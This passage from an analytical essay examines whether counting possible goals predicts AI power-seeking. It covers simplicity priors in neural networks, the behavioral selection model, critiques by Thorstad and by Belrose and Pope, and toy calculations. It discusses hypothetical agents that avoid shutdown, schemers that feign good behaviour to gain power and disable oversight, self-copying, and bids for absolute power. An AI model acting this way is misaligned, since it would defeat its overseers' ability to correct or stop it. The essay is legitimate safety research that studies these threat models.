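Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, which allow about 3 × 10^38 functions. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while in a typical network the probability of each one roughly halves, so every level of complexity has nearly the same total probability. A learner that chose evenly among all functions that fitted 64 of the combinations did no better than chance on the other 64. When the researchers weakened the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing its starting weights from a much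 wider distribution, it got worse at predicting simple functions.

This matters for any argument that counts goals, because most of the goals counted are complicated. As a second example, suppose one goal favours accepting shutdown and 1,022 favour avoiding it. Of those 1,022, two have descriptions one bit longer than that of the first goal, four have descriptions two bits longer, and so on up to 512 with descriptions nine bits longer.

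| Fall in a goal's probability per extra bit | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| By a factor of 1.4 | 98.8% |
| By a factor of 2 | 90% |
| By a factor of 4 | 50% |

If a goal's probability halves with each added bit, the 512 longest goals together are exactly as probable as the single accepting goal. The 1,022 goals together are then only nine times as probable as the accepting one.

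Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider the claim that gradient descent behaves like random drawing likely false for real networks if taken literally. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the chance of ending up in a given region of good solutions is proportional to the region's size. In earlier experiments with at most 32 training examples, random drawing did clearly worse than gradient descent, but estimates based on more data suggested that it would do about as well.

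Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at the range in between. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights reach each level of accuracy in small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The table gives their basic network's accuracy on new images of handwritten digits.

| Training images | Random drawing | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
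|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also generally shrank with more data in the other networks and on a set of clothing images, but gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points at 600 images. So how well random drawing approximates gradient descent depends on the amount of data.

How well random drawing works also depends on the shape of the network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a grid of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that random drawing gets worse as such a network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. In a version without non-linear steps, random drawing improves as the network gets deeper and eventually becomes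 perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for ordinary deep networks. If a small network can explain the data, a large network with randomly drawn weights that fit the data will probably be accurate on new data. This is because the large network contains a huge number of near-copies of the small one. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound on the error rate is w × d × W × D / n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. The bound becomes useless if W grows while n stays fixed, so it doesn't conflict with Alexander and colleagues' result about width.

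All these comparisons use new examples that resemble the training examples. Madhow and Wang's bound, for instance, applies to inputs from the same distribution as the training data. But the forecaster wants to know what an agent does in a situation unlike any in its training, where two procedures that agree on ordinary test data may give different results.

A toy agent with two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. It receives one signal from its operator (+1 for carry on, −1 for stop) and another about its work (+1 if some remains, −1 if none does). It carries on if a times the first signal plus b times the second is positive. In training, the operator says stop exactly when the work is finished, so every agent with a + b above zero behaves perfectly. When the operator later says stop while work remains, an agent carries on if b is larger than a. If the weights are drawn independently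 from the same bell curve centred on zero, half of the agents that fit the training data carry on in this new case.

If the operator's signal is three times as strong (+3 or −3), the share of fitting agents that carry on under random drawing falls to 20%. Under gradient descent from weights near zero, every agent stops after enough updates, because each update adds three times as much to a as to b and the operator's signal comes to dominate. When the signals are equally strong, each update adds the same amount to both weights, so their difference never changes and half the agents carry on, as under random drawing. All of these agents make no errors on data like their training data.

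### Policies without goals

The toy agent has no goal, or at least nobody needs to give it one to work out how likely it is to ignore the operator. If a network's inputs are situations and its outputs are actions, the function it computes is a policy, and P(f | S) is a prior over policies that already takes training into account. For a given situation,

P(power-seeking act) = Σ P(policy given training) × P(power-seeking act given policy and situation)

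where the sum runs over all policies. This replaces the two factors that involve goals in the original sum. The probability of facing each situation still has to come from somewhere else.

Leaving goals out of the distribution removes several doubtful assumptions. We no longer have to assume that the agent maximises anything, and an agent that wants power but overlooks the way to get it counts as one that doesn't take it. Turner and Tadepalli had already extended the counting theorems to decision procedures that needn't be optimal, but their theorems still count the settings that control those procedures.

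A prior over policies also avoids the problem that behaviour never picks out a unique goal. Two forecasters could agree completely about what an agent will do and still disagree about its goals. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that one can describe any behaviour as a collection of motivations, each a desire to do exactly what the AI does in a given context. Similarly, every agent maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact course of action it takes and 0 to everything else.

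The forecaster loses a way to extrapolate from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. If you know that somebody wants to win an election, you can predict a good deal about what they will do in circumstances they have never faced. A list of their past actions is less helpful. With a prior over policies, the forecaster has to extrapolate using only the probabilities of different functions, even for inputs far from the training data.

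For a large model, nobody can compute those probabilities accurately enough. Pakman and colleagues needed 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics processors for one network with about 152,000 two-valued weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, would produce the trained model or a close behavioural match. They got about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. In the example with ten goals, a difference of 5 bits between two policies was enough to reverse the forecast, and 5 bits is about one part in 240 million of that estimate. The basic version of their method typically gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Their improved version is considerably better but still tends to underestimate. Some of the error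 might cancel in a comparison of two similar networks, but each estimate covers only the neighbourhood of a single network. The forecast requires the total probability of all networks that would accept shutdown and of all those that would avoid it.

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned to predict text, so the prior for reinforcement learning is the distribution over policies produced by text prediction training. Random starting weights are a poor guide to that distribution.

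Experiments on small networks could still test whether a prior from random weights predicts what training produces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes experiments that added wrongly labelled examples to the training data. The resulting networks still fitted the original data but did badly on new data, and they occupied much smaller regions of the space of possible weights than networks trained without the bad examples. A similar experiment could train some agents on ordinary data plus examples of accepting shutdown, and others on the same data plus examples of avoiding it. The relative sizes of the regions the two groups occupy would give a prediction of how often agents trained only on the ordinary data accept or avoid shutdown. If gradient descent produced a very different split, as it does for the toy agent with unequal signals, the prior would be unreliable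 for the behaviour the forecaster needs to predict.

### Motivations that survive selection

A middle approach between counting goals and computing the probability of every policy is to group policies by what drives them and ask how well each group would survive training. Mallen and Shlegeris start from cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it represents as leading to a certain result. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that earn reward. The probability that a motivation drives the finished AI therefore depends on how far the behaviour it causes leads to that motivation being selected, and on an implicit prior that covers every other influence. They compare this to updating a prior on evidence.

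Mallen and Shlegeris consider an agent that learns to write code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its answers. An agent that wants reward for its own sake would earn as much as possible. So would a schemer, their term for an agent that wants something different in the long run, such as paperclips, and performs well in order to be deployed and gain the power to make them. An agent with a collection of narrow motivations, such as passing tests and flattering the scorer, could do equally well. An agent that wants to do what its developers intended may do slightly worse, because some of the tests will be wrong and it won't cheat to pass them.

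An invented example illustrates how much a slight disadvantage can matter. Suppose the intended motivation starts with a 99% probability and a rival motivation that earns the maximum reward starts with 1%. If each round of training lowers the odds of the intended motivation by 1%, its probability is 39% after 500 rounds and 0.4% after 1,000. If the reward has no flaws, the probability stays at 99%.

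Selection can't separate motivations that earn the same reward, though, and these often differ most in their consequences. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) stresses that the three maximally successful kinds of agent behave alike in training. Once deployed, a schemer would often try to disable oversight or take power from people, while a patchwork tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such unprecedented strategies competently. To put a probability on power-seeking, the forecaster must therefore rely on the implicit prior, just as Krakovna and Kramar had to choose a distribution over the training-compatible goals.

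Mallen and Shlegeris describe several influences on this prior, which favour different motivations. Simplicity may favour a single general motivation, since one desire for reward can replace many separate rules. Speed may favour the patchwork, since an agent with a habit for each context doesn't have to reason from a distant goal to the task at hand. Human-written text, and documents in which developers describe the behaviour they want, may make the intended motivation more likely from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that much of current language models' behaviour still comes from that early training on text. Many of these models probably never try certain kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning, so training can't reward that cheating. The model includes no numbers for any of these influences.

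The theory does suggest experiments. In one, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An agent that wants to keep its influence declines, as does one that shares its developers' aims. The test can therefore expose reward-seekers but can't distinguish a careful schemer from a trustworthy system. Researchers could check the theory more directly by training matched groups of agents with and without a known flaw in the reward, then seeing whether the motivations that exploit the flaw spread at the predicted rate. They would need a way to identify motivations. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes using a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces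 of its internal processing to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows.

The theory may also leave out the most important influences on an AI's motivations. If an early penalty teaches an agent never to try a certain trick, later training can't reward that trick, so the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on which motivation earns the most reward. Mallen concedes that the theory omits the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motivations, and that such reflection might be the dominant influence on them. He also expects AI systems with better memory and communication to change one another's motivations after deployment, much as culture does among people. A prior taken from training would then describe only the motivations that AI systems start with.

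Mallen and Shlegeris's implicit prior includes the argument that scheming is likely because so many different long-term goals would lead to it. One reader replied that such arguments are valid only if they are grounded in the probabilities that neural networks actually give to the things being counted.

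## The view that counting possible goals predicts nothing

A count of possible goals may mean something only once somebody supplies the probability of each goal. Thorstad thinks the counting adds very little. As Tarsney observes, Thorstad's case is mainly negative. He looks for support for the kind of power-seeking that an argument for catastrophe needs and doesn't find it, but he doesn't argue that AI agents will be harmless.

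### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power are useful for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a catastrophic degree.

Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization requires a premise about the agent's other goals, such as the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires the premise that the agent wants the extra power more than it minds what happens to people.

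Turner and colleagues mostly prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad objects that these bear on a different premise. A theorem about shutdown helps explain why people might fail to switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the agent would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems don't establish this. In the environment with two rooms, an agent with independent uniform rewards avoids shutdown 76.5% of the time, but that environment contains no other agents it could disempower.

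The usual informal argument for the strongest claim is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, which would then want to take over. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little threat. The argument needs an agent that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or one that values some other achievable goal enough to outweigh that concern. The known failures of training are much milder. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

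Thorstad also thinks language models understand morality too well to make such mistakes on a grand scale. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said no, and gave what he considers the correct moral reasons.

This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. The answer shows that the model has learned what people think of giving everyone cancer, but not that this motivates its actions. Thorstad himself treated moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions in his 2024 working paper. A model that answers well in conversation might still take unnecessary administrator rights in the middle of a task, which is the kind of behaviour the SysAdmin benchmark measures.

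### Values an agent could easily have had

His argument against reshuffling is much stronger. An agent in the environment with two rooms might assign 3 to shutdown, 2 to each state in the left room, 1 to each state in the right room, and 0 to the start and the halls. It would then shut down. These eight numbers can be arranged in 1,680 ways, and if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, shutdown is strictly the best option in only 321 of them, or 19%. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it isn't obvious why the other 81% of arrangements should matter.

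Thorstad suggests that the most natural answer involves luck. On this answer, the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements if its designers had made slightly different choices or trained it in a slightly different environment. If so, anyone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad denies that the count is any evidence that the agent could easily have had another arrangement.

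He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He asks whether, with different parents and a different upbringing, he could easily have valued them at −100 and 1. Perhaps some people do, but he doesn't think it is mere luck that he isn't one of them. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. With two outcomes, half of the ways to assign the values rank a crime highest. With four, three-quarters do, and with one kind act and 99 crimes, 99% would. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to have grown up to be a criminal.

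The example is a little unfair, because we already know that most people don't rob old ladies, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent agents. But it shows that the share of an orbit and the probability of a character can differ completely.

Reshuffling also assumes that one can change an agent's values without changing anything else about it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* distinguishes between "clean" goal-directedness, in which an AI has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, and "messy" goal-directedness, in which values, habits and skills are tangled together. He imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will get in the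 way however hard he tries. If AI systems are at all like Bob, reshuffling an agent's values would also change its abilities. A count that gives every reshuffled goal to an equally capable agent would include many agents that couldn't exist.

Thorstad sums up his lesson as "nothing from nothing", and he asks for substantive assumptions about an AI system's architecture, its capacity to learn values and its training environment. The 2024 paper makes the related point that a theorem assuming nothing about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

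### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland shows that the same counting can also produce the opposite forecast. We can calculate what happens for a patient agent with independent uniform rewards when Dreamland's harmless states replace shutdown in the two-room environment.

| Number of states that replace shutdown | Probability that the agent goes there |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original shutdown state) | 23.5% |
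| 3 | 48.6% |
| 10 | 76.5% |
| 100 | 97.1% |

With ten states, the agent chooses to count sheep about as often as it used to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's suggestion that developers could remove the threat by telling the agent about Dreamland is less convincing outside the toy environment. The theorem favours Dreamland only if Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. A program running on one computer can't contain a copy of everything an agent could do with the rest of the world, which includes all the other computers. His point about similar states is harder to answer, because it applies equally to the states that make avoiding shutdown look likely.

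The forecast can change even when the agent's options don't. This matters because a defender could also object that Dreamland gives the agent new options, so the forecast ought to change. A modeller might describe the world after the machine shuts down as a very long series of states, each with its own independent reward, while describing the two rooms as before. The agent can't control which of these states occur, so shutdown is worth roughly their average, which is close to 1/2. The probability that shutdown is best then falls from 23.5% to about 9.4%, although the machine and its choices are the same.

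### States, histories and features

The forecast also depends on what kind of thing the agent's goal assigns values to. Suppose a machine can press two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green. Before it starts, it can either leave the lamp's wire alone or cut it, which keeps the lamp dark. Either way, it then presses one of the buttons at each of ten steps. If it cuts the wire, it gives up power over the lamp.

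The table counts the outcomes that each kind of goal distinguishes. It assumes that their values are independent and identically distributed.

| What the goal assigns values to | Outcomes with the wire cut | Outcomes with the wire intact | Probability of leaving the wire alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The whole sequence of lamp states | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The whole sequence of lamp states and button presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

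In the last row, the tendency to keep power disappears. A machine with a dead lamp can still press its buttons in 1,024 different orders, and a goal over whole histories can give any of these orders the highest value. Neither choice has an advantage, because each history in which the wire is intact can be paired with the one in which the machine cuts the wire and then presses the same buttons. Swapping the values within every pair turns each goal that favours keeping the wire into one that favours cutting it, and vice versa.

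Gallow's grand worlds are also complete histories, yet his agent Sia waits for a later prize 90% of the time. Waiting gives her more plans to choose from, whereas this machine has equally many plans whether or not it cuts the wire. So if goals are this detailed, only the number of plans the agent can tell apart matters, and control over the lamp makes no difference.

Most goals that people write down depend on a few features of the world. Suppose the machine's goal assigns one weight to each step of red light, another to each step of green light, and zero to darkness. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the machine leaves the wire alone 75% of the time, because it cuts the wire only if both weights are negative. But swapping two negative weights leaves both negative, so it is no longer true that at least half of every orbit favours keeping power. The 75%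 comes from the assumption about how often weights are positive, which can't be derived by swapping weights.

### Random chords

All these forecasts apply some form of the principle of indifference, the rule that each possibility gets equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its classic difficulty is a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies to the goals of AI systems. The puzzle is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

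One way to choose a chord is to pick both ends at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner, the chord is longer than a side when the other end falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3. Another way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or we could pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

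Each method treats something as uniformly distributed, and the question doesn't determine what that should be. The post compares this to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. The share of goals that are dangerous likewise depends on how someone lays out the space of goals.

Defenders can answer that some descriptions are more natural than others. This works well for the last row of the lamp example, since hardly anyone would build a machine that cared about the order in which it pressed dead buttons, but it helps less in choosing between 67%, 75% and 99.9%. And we find the dead buttons unnatural because we know something about what people build machines to do, which is already a substantive assumption of the kind Thorstad asks for.

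### The dispute over scheming

A parallel dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives two versions of a counting argument for expecting it. In the strict version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should produce one, other things being equal. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version, though he admits it is "not especially principled".

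*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parody. A neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the examples would, on average, get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. By the strict argument's reasoning, the network should be useless on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

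Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately looked for classifiers that fitted their training data but failed to generalise. They found many that were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached a network that scored 98.5%, even though these bad networks often lay close to it.

The parody has the same form as the strict argument but a false conclusion, so it refutes that argument. It also makes the hazy version look weak, since there are lots of ways to memorise data too. But Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and the parody can't support that. A forecaster who drops the counting argument still has to estimate the probability from other evidence. Belrose and Pope offer some, such as a bias in neural networks towards functions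 whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but cover it only briefly.

In the comments on their post, Steven Byrnes argued that the parody overlooks a better way of counting. The list of goals an AI might have is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. One can make the same point about simplicity, since a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and the bits it leaves open can take any value. Counting specifications this way doesn't predict that networks will memorise their data, because simple functions also leave many bits free. Byrnes assumed the AI was already capable of long-term deception. He conceded that a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation and is some evidence against scheming.

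Another commenter asked what counting adds once every goal has a weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. The commenter also pointed out that in the video game CoinRun, moving the coin around in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, although astronomically many stranger rules would have fitted those episodes equally well.

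A weighted count is simply a prior, and everything then depends on the weights.

In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one defender of counting argued that friendly goals will make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless somebody builds them in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and added that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs quite reliably. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to those of creationists, who calculate that hardly any possible proteins work and conclude that nature couldn't have found them by chance. Neither natural selection of proteins nor training of networks picks at random.

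The defender used invented numbers to illustrate the role that counting still has. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. Training on human text might raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. On these figures, the final probability depends almost entirely on the effect of training. An error of 0.1% in the exponent would change the odds by a factor of about ten billion. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said it provides less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

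The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope cite without endorsing, defends the principle of indifference by restricting it to the variables that explain the others. Indifference between goals would make sense if an AI's goal explained its behaviour and nothing explained the goal. But training explains the goal, so the restricted principle would apply to the random starting weights instead and doesn't support counting goals directly.

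Belrose and Pope also doubt that there are definite goals to count. They compare the worry about hidden goals to Jerry Fodor's argument against natural selection, that evolution can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots. In their view, a goal only summarises behaviour, and evolution just had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet. That may be true of frogs, but a forecaster wants to know what happens in unfamiliar situations, such as when the black dots aren't flies. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate there.

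Scheming could still be likely for reasons unrelated to counting. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of their post objected that it doesn't survey the main arguments for scheming. Carlsmith describes one possibility in which gradient descent turns a system into a schemer because scheming earns more reward. If training actively searched for a goal that led to scheming, it might find one even if such goals were rare. He isn't sure that small adjustments to a network could produce such a goal, but counting possible goals wouldn't answer that question.

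### How tightly training fixes values

A more modest defence of the theorems is that they describe a tendency and were never meant to give a probability. Turner and colleagues present their work as a theory of "the statistical tendencies of optimal policies", and Thorstad's objections don't make the theorems false. But a tendency among reshuffled goals needn't hold among the agents that developers build. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 preprint, tries to avoid this problem by deriving the direction of an agent's incentive without any distribution over goals, but it concedes that this can't predict what the agent will do without the incentive's magnitude.

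Tarsney has a better answer. He says he has given no reason to think real AI agents' goals are random, or close to it. He thinks a default tendency to seek power matters because developers would have to train it out, and before deployment they could hardly be extremely confident that they had succeeded. On this view, ignorance about agents' goals matters to the extent that training doesn't determine them.

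A simple model shows how much that could be. Suppose training makes an agent value shutdown more than each alternative by some margin on average. All these values vary independently between training runs, following bell curves with the same standard deviation. The agent avoids shutdown if it values any alternative more. The table gives the probability that it avoids shutdown for different margins, measured in standard deviations.

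| Average margin in favour of shutdown | 1 alternative | 100 alternatives | 1,000,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 68% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 10 | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |

Thorstad's feelings about old ladies belong in the bottom row, where extra opportunities for crime make no practical difference. An agent whose training only loosely favoured shutdown would belong in the top row, where the number of alternatives matters a great deal. So his objection shows that we can't infer anything from the count alone, but it doesn't show that the count is irrelevant once we know how tightly training fixes an agent's values.

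Even then, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a separate alternative. With a margin of five standard deviations, a million alternatives with independent values give a 45% probability of avoiding shutdown. If the alternatives are as alike as the states in Dreamland and all share one random value, the probability falls to 0.02%.

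## Which situations an agent will face and what seeking power costs

A forecaster who knew exactly how tightly training fixes an agent's values would still have to estimate which decisions the agent will face. The forecasts so far start from one specified decision, such as whether to enter a shutdown state or a room. This sets P(situation) to 1 for that decision and 0 for every other. Gallow knows of no natural way to spread probability over decisions, and he says that interpreting some of his results requires substantive assumptions about which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face.

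### Every computable environment

The most ambitious candidate for the set of situations an agent might face is every environment a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines machine intelligence as average performance across all of them. No uniform distribution over infinitely many environments exists, so Legg and Hutter use a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to environments with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

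In their framework, the environment also determines when the agent receives a reward, so each environment has a built-in goal. One distribution over environments could then supply both P(situation) and the prior over goals, but only if agents want the rewards their environments give them, and trained agents may not.

Very simple worlds get most of the weight. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines an agent's score. A company with servers, employees and lawyers surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so its weight is below one in 10^30. A forecaster who knows that the agent will work in a company can discard all other environments, but still has to weight companies by the length of their descriptions. Suppose two deployments differ only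 in whether somebody monitors the agent. If describing the monitor takes 5 extra bits, the unmonitored deployment has a probability of 97%. If the computer's language instead includes monitoring by default and needs 5 extra bits to leave it out, the unmonitored deployment has a probability of 3%.

The choice of computer (the "reference machine") matters even more for an agent that uses such a distribution as its own beliefs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. When a system of this kind only predicts a sequence of data, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. They show that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

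Their proof starts with any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then build a reference machine that gives a high weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward, forever, once it deviates. As long as the agent expects more than some small reward ε from following the policy, it never deviates, so it never discovers that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. The machine doesn't need to be very strange, because it can imitate an ordinary machine with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is about 10 bits if ε is a thousandth. Two agents with the same goal in the same situation could therefore have different priors of this kind, so that one would never touch its off switch and the other would always disable it.

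Two ways of finding a natural machine that rules these out don't work. Leike and Hutter describe the first, a 2010 attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because the stationary distribution it required doesn't exist. The second is to require a short translation to some standard machine, but the standard machine still has to be chosen.

Unlike AIXI, a forecaster has records of real deployments, which will correct a bad prior over common situations. The records can't do much to correct the prior for a situation that has never occurred, such as an agent's first good chance to take power from people.

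### Resources and deployments

A less ambitious approach is to model only the part of the world that matters, in simplified form. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to make precise the claim that advanced AI systems would by default have incentives to gather resources. As Tarsney describes their model, the environment is divided into regions, and the agent decides how to allocate resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step generate new ones at the next.

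Such a model shows why an agent might strip a region it doesn't care about, but the result depends on the model's rules. For example, an agent with one unit of resources might be able to use 0.1 units to strip a neighbouring region and get 0.5 back. If nobody resists, it ends up with 1.4 units, so any agent that can use more resources strips the region. If the inhabitants might resist and take everything the agent has, an agent that values every unit equally still strips the region when the chance of this is below 29%. If the agent's utility rises with the square root of its resources, the limit is about 15%. An agent that has no use for more than one unit won't accept any risk.

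A commenter on *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, raised the same issue by asking how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model and how relevant the model is to reality. But the commenter expected convergence to appear in a wide class of such models. That may well be right, but calculating P(situation) would still require a probability for each model in the class.

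The third candidate is a list of realistic deployments. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name several conditions that matter for an AI system acting on its own, including its capability, autonomy and access to outside systems, how long it persists and how weak the safeguards are, but they don't assign probabilities to them. A company could estimate some of these from its own records, such as how often its agents hold credentials that would let them copy themselves to another server.

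A forecast based on such frequencies has to account for the same agent facing many situations with the same goals. Suppose a prior over goals gives a 10% probability that an agent would take a certain kind of opportunity, and the opportunity comes up ten times. If a new agent with independently drawn goals faced each one, the probability that at least one of them took it would be 65%. If one agent with fixed goals faces all ten, that probability is still 10%, but an agent that takes the first would take them all. Thousands of copies of one trained network are probably closer to the single agent with fixed goals.

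The list of situations also depends on the agent. An agent that wants power can look for opportunities to gain it, and one that behaves well for a year may receive wider access as a result. Estimates based on last year's deployments would then understate how often such opportunities arise.

### Absolute power

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most informative about the largest opportunities to gain power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants. The veto and the push appealed to different agents, but absolute power is at least as good as either for every agent.

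Tarsney concedes that nobody is likely to have absolute power, and that it may be impossible if one describes outcomes in enough detail. But expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly, so an agent would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. He expects nearly absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world of many rivals, like the present human one, even the most powerful can't aspire to anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually carries great risks and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may then be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do.

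This seems right as a comparison of prizes. But most of the difficulty is in the exceptions for good prospects and high costs, because they depend on the agent's goals. Gallow makes this point against people who say that seeking power will cost a superintelligence very little. He says a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires.

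### A risky bid

Tarsney would most like to see a calculation for a bid for power that has a limited chance of success and leaves the agent with a lot to lose, but leaves that work to others. The following calculation is new. Suppose the bid succeeds with probability p. Success gives the agent nearly absolute power, so it gets its favourite outcome, worth 1. Failure gives it the worst outcome, worth 0. If it doesn't bid, it keeps the status quo, worth s. The bid has an expected utility of p, so the agent bids when s is less than p.

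This is the same kind of decision as Maria's about the promotion, but with much higher stakes. The probability of a bid is the probability that s lies below p, which depends on the prior over s. A Beta distribution is convenient because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that determine where the probability is concentrated. Beta(1,9) is the distribution of the lowest of nine uniform draws and averages 0.1, so it describes agents that find the status quo nearly worthless compared with what they could have. Beta(9,1) is the distribution of the highest of the nine and averages 0.9, so it describes agents that are nearly satisfied.

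| Chance that a bid succeeds | s is uniform | s follows Beta(1,9) | s follows Beta(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% | One in a billion |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 99% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 91% |

The bottom row supports Tarsney's claim. Even mostly satisfied agents usually take absolute power when they can get it very easily. In the top row, the probability of a bid for power differs by a factor of more than 600 million between the second and third priors. As with Maria's promotion, the prior matters most when the attempt is unlikely to succeed.

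The value of s depends largely on how quickly an agent runs out of uses for resources. Suppose people allow it a millionth of the resources it would control after taking over. If its utility is proportional to resources, s is one in a million, and it bids for power whenever its chance of success is better than that. If a ten-millionth of those resources would already give it half its maximum utility, s is 0.91. Both agents could want the same kind of thing, such as proofs of theorems, and differ only in how much they value the billionth proof.

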